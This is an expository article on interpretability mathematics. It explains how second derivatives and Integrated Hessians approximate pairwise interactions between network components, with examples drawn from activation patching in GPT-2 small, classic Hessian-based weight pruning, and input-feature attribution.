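# Second-order gradient approximations of interactions between neural network components

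## What an interaction between two components is, and how second derivatives describe it

Two components of a neural network interact when the effect of changing both together differs from the sum of their separate effects. A second-order gradient approximation estimates this difference from second derivatives. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal computations, usually change one component at a time and record what happens to the output. This works well when effects add up, but often they do not. For example, if two components do the same job, removing either one changes almost nothing, while removing both changes a great deal. Testing every pair directly takes a very large number of runs. Second derivatives can be used instead, with less computation, because a second derivative with respect to two quantities measures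 how the influence of one changes as the other changes.

### Components and activation patching

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running sum at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers carry information between positions. Each consists of several parallel *attention heads*. A head computes weights over the tokens so far, then adds a transformed, weighted mixture of their residual streams to the stream at the current position. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers sit between the attention layers and process each position separately through many simple units called neurons. Finally, the network converts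 the stream into one number for every possible next token, the *logit*. A higher logit makes a token more probable.

A *component* here is any part of the network whose output, or activation, an experimenter can replace. It may be an attention head, an MLP neuron, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set.

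The most-studied test case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, predicts the right name. It scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this type and was positive in 99.3% of them.

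Researchers use *activation patching* to find out which components produce that score. They choose a contrasting input that is similar to the original except in the property under study, run the network on it, and save the activations. They then run the network on the original input, replace one component's activation with the saved value, recompute all later layers, and measure the change in the score.

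The components that such an experiment can find depend on the contrasting input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several contrasts for the indirect-object sentence. If the second clause begins with Mary instead of John, the names and their positions stay the same and only their roles switch, so patching finds the components that carry the identity and position of the indirect object. If the contrasting sentence has three different names, no name occurs twice, so patching also finds the components that detect the repetition. Both the effect of a patch and the interaction between two patches therefore depend on the pair of inputs as well as on the network.

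### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. A *circuit* is a subset of components that together account for most of a behaviour. Some of these heads detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this information to the last position, where it causes three *name mover* heads to attend to "Mary" rather than "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. Two negative name movers push the output away from "Mary".

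The researchers then knocked out all three name movers at once by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now wrote the name to the output. The eight strongest of these were labelled *backup name movers*.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In their version of the experiment, which sets a head's output to zero, removing the three name movers lowers the margin of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. Adding up the individual effects of all eleven heads, even if each were measured perfectly, would therefore miss nearly half of the group's effect.

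### The definition

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use a notation that covers both single patches and pairs. Let a_i be the activation of component i on the original input and a_i′ its activation on the contrasting one. The difference δ_i = a_i′ − a_i is the component's *patch direction*. Each component also has a number t_i that scales its patch, and F(t) is the score when each component receives the shift t_i·δ_i and later layers recompute. F(0) is the score of the unpatched run. Setting one t_i to 1 and the rest to 0 gives an ordinary activation patch. Values between 0 and 1 give partial patches, which a program can easily run even though natural inputs may not produce them.

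For two components i and j, with every other dial at 0, the *pairwise interaction* is

I_ij = F(both) − F(i) − F(j) + F(neither)

where the brackets name the components that the experimenter patches. This is the joint effect minus the two separate effects, with the unpatched score subtracted from each. Grouped differently, it is [F(both) − F(j)] − [F(i) − F(neither)], the effect of patching i when j is already patched, less the effect of patching i when j is intact. If the two numbers agree, j makes no difference to what i does.

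The four-term difference predates activation patching. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) applies it to input features that are either present or absent, and treats it as the discrete counterpart of a second derivative. The appendix to *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) divides the difference by the two step sizes and shows that if the result is non-zero, the output cannot be written as a sum of terms that each depend on a single feature.

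Two hypothetical gates show what the sign of the interaction means. Suppose a component C computes "A or B". On the original input, A and B are both on and C outputs 1. On the contrasting input, both are off and C outputs 0. Patching either A or B alone leaves the output at 1, but patching both brings it to 0, so the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. If C instead computes "A and B", patching either one alone already brings the output to 0, so the interaction is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1. Heimersheim and Nanda introduced these gates to explain why single patches from the contrasting run into the original run overlook redundant parts, and why single patches in the reverse direction overlook parts that depend on each other. They connect OR gates with backup heads, and AND gates with cases where a later head depends on an earlier one. For the gate by itself, the interaction is the same in both directions,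 because swapping "patched" and "unpatched" for both components leaves the four-term sum unchanged.

Papers use different sign conventions for interactions. Gong and colleagues, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how much a patch lowers the score instead of the signed change in the score. Their pairwise interactions are therefore −I_ij, and a redundant pair has a positive interaction.

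Additive shifts and ordinary patching also differ for *serial pairs*, in which the earlier component feeds the later one. The function F adds the shift δ_j to whatever the later component computes, while ordinary patching overwrites the later activation with a_j′, which erases any effect the earlier patch had on it. The two methods give the same result for one patch but can differ a lot for two. Take a linear network in which i affects the score only through j. Under the additive shift, the two effects sum and I_ij is zero. Under overwriting, patching i has no effect once j is fixed, so I_ij is minus the whole effect of i. A derivative of the shifted network and a pair of overwriting patches can therefore give different values for a serial pair even when both are calculated correctly.

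Even a complete table of pairwise interactions can miss effects that depend on larger groups. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in an essay on attributing behaviour to interactions, give the example of a classifier that decides whether a sentence is French. Replacing one or two words of a long sentence with English words hardly changes the result, so each pair of words has an interaction close to zero, although the words together determine the result. The effect appears in the higher-order terms, for triples and larger groups, and only an experiment on a larger set can reveal it, such as the knockout of all three name movers at once.

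### Gradient, Hessian and the second-order expansion

The *gradient* of F is the list of its first derivatives, one for each dial. Its entry g_i is the rate at which the score changes as dial i starts to move from 0. The *Hessian* is the square table of second derivatives. Its entry G_ij, in row i and column j, is the rate at which g_i changes as dial j starts to move. The order of differentiation doesn't matter for smooth functions, so G_ij = G_ji.

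Taylor's theorem uses these numbers to predict F away from the point where someone computed them. To second order,

F(t) ≈ F(0) + Σ_i g_i·t_i + ½ Σ_i G_ii·t_i² + Σ_{i<j} G_ij·t_i·t_j

The first sum is the linear approximation. When one dial is at 1 and the rest are at 0, it reduces to g_i, the estimate known as attribution patching. The second sum contains each component's *own curvature*, which is how the slope along its patch direction changes as that component is patched. The third contains the *cross terms*, which have no factor of ½ because each pair occurs twice in the table.

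Setting the dials to the four combinations gives

F(i) ≈ F(0) + g_i + ½G_ii

F(j) ≈ F(0) + g_j + ½G_jj

F(both) ≈ F(0) + g_i + g_j + ½G_ii + ½G_jj + G_ij

and in the four-term difference everything cancels except the last item, so that I_ij ≈ G_ij. Own curvature drops out of the interaction entirely. Conversely, the cross term is absent from both single patches. A researcher can therefore correct every single-component estimate for its curvature, or replace all of them with exact measurements, and still know nothing about any pair.

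*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) states the same quantities in terms of activations. If H is the Hessian of the score with respect to the activations, then G_ii = δ_iᵀH_iiδ_i and G_ij = δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j. A head's output is a vector, so H_ij is a block of second derivatives, one for each pairing of an entry in i's output with an entry in j's. Multiplying the block by the patch directions δ_i and δ_j, one on each side, reduces it to a single number for this particular pair of inputs. Doubling the patch on i alone doubles the cross term, G_ij, and quadruples i's own curvature, G_ii.

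### The interaction as an average over partial patches

The Taylor formula alone does not show how large its error can be, but an exact formula for I_ij does. G_ij(s, u) denotes the mixed second derivative of F when dial i is set to s and dial j to u. The cross term G_ij is its value at (0, 0).

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the effect of patching i equals its slope added up along the way. With j intact, that effect is the integral of ∂F/∂t_i at (s, 0) as s runs from 0 to 1; with j patched, it is the integral of the same slope at (s, 1). Subtracting the first from the second gives I_ij. At each s, the two slopes differ by the amount that the slope changes as dial j runs from 0 to 1, which is again an integral, this time of the mixed second derivative. Hence

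I_ij = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ G_ij(s, u) du ds

All the combinations of partial patches form a square with sides of length 1. Its area is 1, so the double integral is the average of the mixed second derivative over the square. This formula is exact and requires only that F have continuous second derivatives. GeLU and SiLU, two activation functions common in language models, meet this requirement, as does the softmax function that produces attention weights. ReLU does not, because its graph has a kink at zero.

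Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a result of the same form for a single component and everything that bypasses it in the residual stream. The interaction between the two equals the Hessian averaged over a parallelogram of intermediate states, multiplied on one side by the change in the component and on the other by the change in the bypass. The absolute value of the interaction is at most the product of the sizes of the two changes and the greatest curvature in the parallelogram. The interaction can therefore only be small when the contrasting inputs barely differ, and it is zero when the network's response is linear over the parallelogram, however large the patches.

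The second-order estimate uses G_ij in place of I_ij, which replaces the average of the mixed second derivative over the square with its value at one corner. The error is small if this derivative is nearly constant over the square. If it changes at a rate of at most M_i in one direction and M_j in the other, the error is at most (M_i + M_j)/2. These rates are third derivatives, so a second-order calculation at the unpatched run does not compute them.

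### Two worked examples

The simplest interaction is a product, F = t₁·t₂. The score is 0 with neither component patched, 0 with only one patched and 1 with both, so the entire effect is interaction and I = 1. The mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere on the square, so its corner value equals its average and the second-order estimate is exact. The same is true of any F with no terms above second order. MacLeod and colleagues also work through a product, and point out that when one factor is zero, the other does not matter. They warn that leaving interactions unmeasured means assuming they are zero.

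The second example is a gate that is almost fully open:

F = σ(8 − 6t₁ − 6t₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve and is nearly flat at both ends. When neither component is patched, its argument is 8, which is well into the upper flat part, so the function is *saturated*. Patching one component lowers the argument to 2, where σ is still about 0.88. Patching both lowers it to −4, where σ is about 0.02. The function therefore acts as a softened OR gate, and is a rough model of a name mover with one backup.

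| Patched | F | Mixed second derivative at that corner |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9997 | −0.012 |
| component 1 | 0.8808 | −2.88 |
| component 2 | 0.8808 | −2.88 |
| both | 0.0180 | +0.61 |

The interaction is 0.0180 − 0.8808 − 0.8808 + 0.9997 = −0.744. The cross term at the unpatched run is −0.012, which has the right sign but is about 62 times too small in magnitude.

The averaging formula accounts for the rest. As we move away from the unpatched corner, the mixed second derivative falls to about −3.46 where the two dials sum to 1.11. It then rises, crossing zero where they sum to 4/3, and is positive beyond that line. Its average over the square is −0.744, and its value at each of the four corners is far from that average. At the one-patch corners, the derivative overstates the interaction almost fourfold. It has the wrong sign at the both-patched corner, where an experimenter who started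 from the contrasting run would compute it.

The cross term at the corner estimates the interaction more accurately when the patches are small. When both patch directions are cut to a tenth of their length, the true interaction is −0.000226 and the cross term is −0.000121, so the estimate is too small by a factor of 1.9 instead of 62. But activation patching replaces the whole activation, so the two inputs determine the size of the patch.

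Ranking interactions by the cross term at one corner can also put them in the wrong order. If we lower the 8 in the gate to 6, the four scores become 0.9975, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.0025, and the interaction is exactly zero because the negative and positive regions of the square now cancel. But the cross term at the unpatched run grows in magnitude from −0.012 to −0.088, so this gate would rank above the original, which has a strong interaction.

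### How many runs the exact answer takes

Measuring the interactions between all pairs of n components on one prompt takes n(n − 1)/2 runs with both components of a pair patched, plus n runs with a single component patched and one unpatched run. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so its 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs. Averaging over a hundred prompts takes more than a million runs, even in GPT-2 small.

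For that reason, experimenters who measure pairs exactly tend to choose a few components first. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) maps the interactions between ten heads of the indirect-object circuit, or 45 pairs. Experimenters usually base this choice on single patches or earlier studies, so they can easily leave out a backup head. Dividing the model into finer components produces far more pairs. Ten thousand neurons form about 50 million, and Zhang and colleagues work with models that have tens of thousands of components in each layer. Researchers accept an estimate taken from a single corner because a backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients, returns derivatives for many components at once.

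## Hessians for weights and input features, 1989 to 2021

Researchers first used the second-order expansion on weights, the numbers that a network learns in training. A trained network often has more weights than its task requires, and deleting some of them makes it smaller and faster. Setting a weight to zero and measuring the error again gives the exact effect of the deletion on the error, but this takes one evaluation for every weight and another for every pair. The procedure is the same as activation patching, except that it uses a weight instead of the activation, zero instead of the contrasting value, and the training error instead of the score.

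### Pruning without and with the cross terms

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), estimated these costs for a network that classified handwritten digits. It had 2,578 free parameters, so the Hessian of its error had more than six million entries. They simplified the expansion in three ways. They trained the network to a minimum of the error, where the gradient is zero and the first-order terms vanish. They dropped everything above second order. They also dropped the cross terms, which amounts to assuming that deleting several weights costs the sum of the separate costs. The estimated cost of deleting a weight u_k, its *saliency*, is then

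s_k = ½ h_kk·u_k²

where h_kk is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. Deleting the weight shifts it by −u_k, so the saliency is half the weight's own curvature, ½G_kk, for that shift.

This reduced the computation, because a backward recursion much like the one for gradients gives every h_kk with about as much computation as a gradient. Deleting the lowest-saliency weights first also raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first. The sum of the saliencies predicted the measured error well up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters, but not beyond that. Le Cun and colleagues explain that off-diagonal terms matter more as more weights are deleted (800 weights already form 319,600 pairs), and that terms above second order matter more once larger weights are deleted. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters and keep almost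 the same performance. That does not mean the cross terms were small, because retraining can repair damage that the saliencies did not predict.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), kept the cross terms. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes one weight and adjusts all the others to compensate. Among all weight changes δw that bring weight w_q to zero, it finds the one with the smallest second-order cost, ½δwᵀHδw. The solution and its cost are

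δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq)·H⁻¹e_q

L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

Here H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, [H⁻¹]_qq is its q-th diagonal entry, and e_q is the vector with 1 in position q and 0 elsewhere. If the Hessian is diagonal, L_q reduces to the saliency of Optimal Brain Damage.

Suppose two weights both equal 1, and the Hessian has 1 in both diagonal positions and 0.9 in both off-diagonal positions. Optimal Brain Damage assigns each weight a saliency of 0.5, so it predicts that deleting both will increase the error by 1.0. The quadratic error rises by 1.9, because the cross term adds 0.9. Deleting only one weight and raising the other from 1 to 1.9 increases the error by only 0.095. The two weights are nearly interchangeable, like the name movers and their backups, and only the off-diagonal entry contains this information.

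Hassibi and Stork found strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they examined, with many off-diagonal entries as large as the diagonal ones. In one test, they trained a nine-weight network from several starting points to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Optimal Brain Surgeon always picked a weight the network could do without, while the other methods sometimes picked one whose removal retraining could not repair. On the three MONK's problems, benchmark tasks built on logical rules, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 at the same accuracy. It also cut a network for pronouncing English text from 5,546 weights to 1,560 with one round of retraining, and the test error fell.

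Hassibi and Stork built the inverse Hessian in a single pass over the training data, but for a network with n weights, the computation is proportional to the number of examples times n², and the matrix has n² entries. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, so its full Hessian would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries.

Their Hessian also measures something different from the cross terms of a logit difference. To keep the calculation manageable, they assumed that the trained network's outputs match their targets, which removes the network's second derivatives and leaves only products of first derivatives. The off-diagonal entries come from squaring the error, and they appear even in a linear network. If the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, half the squared error has the cross derivative x₁x₂ with respect to the two weights, although neither weight changes the other's effect on the output.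 If the score were a logit difference, the interaction in this network would be zero.

### The Hessian at the input

For input features, the direct counterpart is the second derivative of the output with respect to two features, ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j, at the input in question. *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cui, Marttinen and Kaski, 2019) starts from this score. If x₁ and x₂ interact only through a term β₁₂x₁x₂, the score equals β₁₂ everywhere. Otherwise it can vary from point to point. The score is a rate per unit of each feature, so estimating the interaction for a particular change requires multiplying it by the two step sizes, as the cross term G_ij does.

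The Group Expected Hessian uses a trained network to find interactions in data, such as those between genes and drugs. It gives each pair of input features one score for the whole dataset, and is a compromise between two simpler ways of averaging second derivatives over the data points. Taking absolute values before averaging finds any pair whose second derivative is non-zero somewhere, but it also adds up the noise. Averaging before taking the absolute value lets the noise cancel, but positive and negative interactions in different regions cancel too. The Group Expected Hessian sorts the data points into clusters, averages the signed values within each cluster, and then combines the absolute values of those averages. The network is Bayesian, meaning that training produces a probability distribution over each weight instead of one value, so every interaction score comes with a range of uncertainty.

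Cui and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the target values of three public datasets 500 times, which removes every real interaction. With 95% intervals, about 5% of pairs should still appear significant by chance.

| Dataset | Average, then absolute value | Group Expected Hessian | Absolute value, then average |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 1.5% | 9.7% | 100% |
| Bike sharing | 1.7% | 4.2% | 21.0% |
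| Energy efficiency | 1.3% | 5.1% | 8.9% |

Averaging first produces the low rates in the first column, but on simulated data with seven real interactions, it missed two because their effects are symmetric and cancel out when averaged over the data.

They also applied the score to hidden units in a small image network, which they trained to recognise one particular pair of handwritten digits, such as a 7 on the left and a 0 on the right. In a late layer, the strongest interaction was between a unit that responded to a left-hand 7 and one that responded to a right-hand 0. This is an interaction between internal components in the sense used here, except that the researchers measured it by derivatives alone and did not patch the two units.

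Under smoothness assumptions, Cui and colleagues prove that the error in the interaction scores is at most proportional to the network's prediction error. A survey, *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), objects that current training methods may not make Bayesian neural networks accurate enough for the scores to be reliable. The experiments partly support this objection, since two competing methods were better at recovering artificially added interactions on the energy dataset, which has only about 600 rows. The objection matters less to someone studying the network itself, because an interaction that the network learned by mistake is still part of how it works.

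"Expected Hessian" has two meanings in this literature. Cui and colleagues average over the data points at which they take derivatives, which summarises many local scores. A later score, *Expected Hessians*, averages over *baselines*, reference inputs that stand for the absence of information. It takes derivatives at points between each baseline and the input, so the averaging is part of computing each local score.

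### Two ways for the Hessian to be zero

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, describe two situations in which the Hessian at the input misses interactions entirely.

One problem arises from ReLU, the activation function max(0, x). Its graph is two straight pieces, so a network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, and its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. For example, the function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is an "and" gate, so its exact interaction is 1, but its second derivative is zero both when the two features are off and when they are on. The whole interaction comes from the kink along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where the other two inputs lie and the second derivative does not exist.

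Their remedy is to replace each ReLU in the trained network with a smooth approximation, SoftPlus:

SoftPlus_β(x) = (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βx))

The published paper has a minus sign in the exponent, which would give the mirror image of the SoftPlus curve and must be a misprint. β sets how sharply SoftPlus bends, and a large β brings it close to ReLU. Its second derivative is a bump around zero with height β/4 and an area that is always 1. SoftPlus therefore spreads ReLU's kink over a short interval where derivatives exist. The researchers do not retrain the network after replacing ReLU with SoftPlus. They cite a proof that the outputs and first-order attributions hardly change, but this cannot hold for second derivatives, which were zero with ReLU.

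A smooth function can still be flat at the input. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on XOR with two binary features. The network is saturated at all four possible inputs, so every entry of the Hessian is close to zero there, although the two features interact. Averaging the Hessian over the dataset does not help, because the dataset contains only these four points. The softened OR gate of the previous section, σ(8 − 6t₁ − 6t₂), is a milder case. Its cross term is −0.012 at the unpatched run, where the exact interaction is −0.744, and averaging the second derivative over all four corners gives −1.29. SoftPlus has the same weakness, because for large β the bump in its second derivative is so narrow that most inputs lie outside it. The derivatives therefore have to be taken at points between the endpoints.

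### From Integrated Gradients to Integrated Hessians

*Integrated Gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, already did this for single features. It draws a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the line, and multiplies by the change in the feature:

φ_i(x) = (x_i − x_i′) ∫₀¹ ∂_i f(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here ∂_i is the derivative with respect to feature i, and α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. For an image classifier, the baseline may be a black image. The scores of all features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*.

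If we treat the two dials of the gate as features and the unpatched run as the baseline, the gradient at the baseline is −0.002 for each dial, while Integrated Gradients gives −0.491 for each. The Integrated Gradients scores sum to −0.982, the full effect of patching both components. Each score is larger in magnitude than the effect of patching one component alone, −0.119, because both dials move along the path and each score includes half of their interaction.

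Janizek and colleagues observed that φ_i is itself a differentiable function of the input, so a second application of Integrated Gradients can explain it in turn. They define the score Γ_ij as the credit that feature j receives for the value φ_i:

Γ_ij(x) = (x_j − x_j′) ∫₀¹ ∂_j φ_i(x′ + β(x − x′)) dβ

From here on, β is a second fraction along the path and no longer the sharpness of SoftPlus. For two different features, the derivation takes two steps. We first differentiate φ_i with respect to x_j. This feature enters the integral only through α(x_j − x_j′), so the chain rule brings out a factor α:

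∂_j φ_i(x) = (x_i − x_i′) ∫₀¹ α·∂_i∂_j f(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Then we evaluate this expression at the point x′ + β(x − x′) instead of x. The distance from the baseline shrinks by the factor β, so x_i − x_i′ becomes β(x_i − x_i′), and the point inside the integral becomes x′ + αβ(x − x′). Substituting into the definition gives *Integrated Hessians*:

Γ_ij(x) = (x_i − x_i′)(x_j − x_j′) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ·∂_i∂_j f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

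For i = j, differentiating φ_i also acts on the factor x_i − x_i′ in front of its integral. The product rule therefore adds a first-order term:

Γ_ii(x) = (x_i − x_i′) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂_i f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ + (x_i − x_i′)² ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ·∂_i² f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

Janizek and colleagues call Γ_ii the *main effect* of feature i. It contains slopes as well as curvature, unlike the own curvature G_ii.

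Completeness now holds for each row and for the whole table, since the scores in feature i's row add up to φ_i and all the scores together add up to f(x) − f(x′). A feature's main effect is therefore φ_i minus its interactions with all other features. If it has no interactions, its main effect equals its Integrated Gradients score. The table is symmetric, like the Hessian, so Γ_ij = Γ_ji. A separate axiom, symmetry preservation, applies to two features that can be swapped without changing the function's output. If their values are equal in the input and equal in the baseline, they have the same interaction with any third feature.

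In practice, a program replaces the double integral with a sum over sampled values of α and β. Completeness provides a check on this approximation, since the entries should add up to the difference between the two outputs. Janizek and colleagues found that about 50 samples were often enough and that they never needed as many as 300. Smoother networks need fewer samples. For a single layer with SoftPlus, they prove that the number of points needed for a given accuracy grows at most with the square of the sharpness parameter. Lowering this parameter therefore saves computation, but the smoothed network being explained then resembles the original less closely.

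When no single baseline is natural, Expected Hessians draws many baselines from the training data and averages the same expression over them. On synthetic data built from products of features, this averaging ranked the interactions better than any single baseline tested.

### Tests on known functions and on text

On the XOR network, with both features off as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of 0 whether both are on or both are off, so its scores don't distinguish the two inputs. When both are on, Integrated Hessians gives main effects of 5.48 and off-diagonal entries of −5.48. Each feature would raise the output by itself, but the negative interaction cancels the increase.

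Janizek and colleagues then timed Integrated Hessians on five-layer networks with 5, 50 and 500 input features, computing every pairwise interaction for 1,000 samples. They compared it with methods including the Shapley Interaction Index, which averages the four-term difference over all combinations of the remaining features. They estimated that the index would take about 1,000 hours for 500 features, even using only 200 random combinations, and did not finish the run. In the paper's preprint, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) report that Integrated Hessians is slower than the existing methods when there are few features but becomes faster than them as the number grows. This is because graphics processors can compute the rows of a Hessian in parallel, while the other methods run the model separately for each pair. The number of passes Integrated Hessians needs still grows with the square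 of the number of features.

To test the accuracy of Integrated Hessians, the researchers adapted a benchmark called Remove and Retrain. They generated ten random features and a label that was a weighted sum of 20 interactions, drawn from the 45 possible pairs. In different versions, the interaction was a product, a maximum, a minimum, or the hyperbolic tangent or cosine of a sum. A three-layer network learned the label almost perfectly. Each method then ranked the interactions in every sample. The researchers went down each ranking, multiplying each interaction's term in the label by random noise, retraining the network and recording the error. A method that ranks the largest terms first makes the error rise fastest. Integrated Hessians beat the Hessian at the input and three other heuristic methods on all five kinds of interaction, and matched the Shapley Interaction Index and the Shapley-Taylor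 index.

This benchmark tests only the order of the scores, so a method that returned a quarter of every interaction would do as well as an exact one. Its labels contain only pairs, so it doesn't test how a method handles effects that depend on three or more features.

ArchDetect, from *How does this interaction affect me?*, was one of the losing methods. It computes the exact four-term difference for each pair, once with all other features at the input and once with them at the baseline. Derivatives along a path may rank interactions better than exact measurements do, but the loss could also come from how ArchDetect defines its score. It divides each difference by the two step sizes and squares the result. For a label term c·x_i·x_j this gives c², which is the same in every sample, while the size of the term that the benchmark perturbs depends on x_i and x_j. The two Shapley indices, which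 use the same differences without this division, tied with Integrated Hessians.

Leaving out the step sizes probably also explains a result in the preprint, where Janizek and colleagues compared each method's scores with the true terms on five features. When the terms were products, the Hessian ranked the pairs perfectly over the whole dataset, but its rank correlation with the true terms within single samples was 0.008, compared with 0.991 for Integrated Hessians. Multiplying the Hessian by the two feature values should have worked well for products even within single samples. When the terms were maxima and minima, Integrated Hessians reached only 0.313 within single samples. The Shapley Interaction Index, which uses exact differences, did no better, at 0.271.

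Janizek and colleagues' first example is the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer fine-tuned on film reviews, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. Integrated Hessians gives "not" and "bad" a positive interaction in the transformer, but gives mostly negative interactions in the convolutional network, such as between "movie" and "bad". This fits the two predictions, although the researchers did not check the scores by removing the words together and separately.

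They found redundancy in the same model. In the phrase "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the four adjectives interact negatively with "movie" but positively with one another. The model is 99.81% confident that the review is negative with one adjective and 99.84% confident with four, so the other three add almost nothing, like extra true inputs to an OR gate.

### How the score differs from pairwise patching

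To compare Integrated Hessians with patching, we can take the unpatched run as the baseline and the run with every component patched as the input. The differences x_i − x_i′ then become the patch directions. If there are only two components, the off-diagonal entry is

Γ_ij = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ·G_ij(αβ, αβ) dα dβ

where G_ij(s, u) is the mixed second derivative with the dials at s and u. The exact interaction is the plain average of G_ij(s, u) over the whole square. The two formulas look similar, but they generally give different numbers.

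The product x₁·x₂ is the simplest example of this. Its exact interaction and its mixed second derivative are both 1 everywhere. The formula for Γ₁₂ therefore reduces to the integral of the weight αβ, which is ½ × ½ = ¼. The two off-diagonal entries sum to ½. The other ½ appears on the diagonal as two main effects of ¼ each, both from the first-order term, although neither feature has an effect alone.

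Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, derive the general rule for a product of powers. If feature x_i has exponent m_i and the exponents sum to M, each main effect receives the share m_i²/M² and each pair receives 2m_i·m_j/M², counting both of its entries. More uneven exponents therefore shift more of the total from the pairs to the main effects. In x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, the pair receives 2% of the total and the main effect of x₁ receives 98%, although the function is zero whenever either feature is zero.

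The table below compares the scores on five functions, with a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones. The ReLU row gives the limit as SoftPlus becomes sharp.

| Function | Exact interaction of 1 and 2 | Hessian at the baseline | Integrated Hessians, one off-diagonal entry | Integrated Hessians, one diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ (XOR) | −2 | −2 | −0.500 | 0.500 |
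| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.173 | 0.327 |
| σ(8 − 6x₁ − 6x₂) | −0.744 | −0.012 | −0.137 | −0.354 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

For the saturated gate, Integrated Hessians improves on the corner Hessian by a factor of eleven, but each off-diagonal entry is still less than a fifth of the exact interaction, −0.744. Part of the gap comes from the weights, which add up to ¼ rather than 1. Multiplying by four to correct for this gives only −0.546.

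The rest comes from where the method takes its derivatives. Its path keeps the two dials equal, so it follows the diagonal of the square and misses the corners where only one component is patched, even though the exact interaction depends on the scores there. For this gate, the mixed second derivative depends only on the sum of the dials, so we can compare the two averages directly. The plain average gives the most weight to sums near 1, where more of the square's area lies, and this is close to where the second derivative reaches −3.46. Integrated Hessians gives the most weight to points where both dials are about 0.37. The gate is still largely saturated there, and the second derivative is about −0.9.

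The off-diagonal entry also depends on the baseline. It is −0.137 when we start from the unpatched run and −0.047 when we start from the run with both components patched. The exact interaction is −0.744 in both directions.

When there are more than two components, Integrated Hessians varies all of them along its path. For the function x₁x₂x₃, the exact interaction of each pair is zero when the third factor is held at zero, but Integrated Hessians divides the three-way effect equally among all nine entries of the table. A non-zero entry for a pair can therefore come from an interaction between those two components alone or from an interaction in a larger group that includes both.

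### Dividing the total as a different goal

Janizek and colleagues wanted to divide the whole change in output between baseline and input among features and pairs, and to connect each interaction with the first-order scores of its two features. They were not trying to estimate the result of patching two components. Integrated Hessians achieves both aims by construction. On the gate, its four entries add up to −0.982, the full effect of patching both components. The exact separate effects and the exact interaction also add up to this total (−0.119 − 0.119 − 0.744), but only because the gate has no other components. For x₁x₂x₃, the exact single and pairwise effects are all zero, although the output changes from 0 to 1.

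The same difference in aims explains a dispute over ArchAttribute, a rival score that measures how much the output changes when a whole group of features moves from the baseline to the input. *How does this interaction affect me?* compares it with Integrated Hessians. Janizek and colleagues object that ArchAttribute measures the group's total contribution, including each feature's separate effect, and so is not an interaction. On the gate, it would give the pair −0.982. Janizek and colleagues also discuss the Shapley-Taylor index, which never credits a pure pairwise interaction to a single feature but does not connect interactions with first-order scores. They consider the choice between these properties subjective.

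The defence holds for explaining a prediction as a whole, but it gives no reason to read an entry of the table as the result of an experiment on two components. Zhang and Wang later tried Integrated Hessians on the internal components of language models for a third goal, to estimate the effects of single patches. Their own second-order correction was more accurate than Integrated Hessians on all nine tasks.

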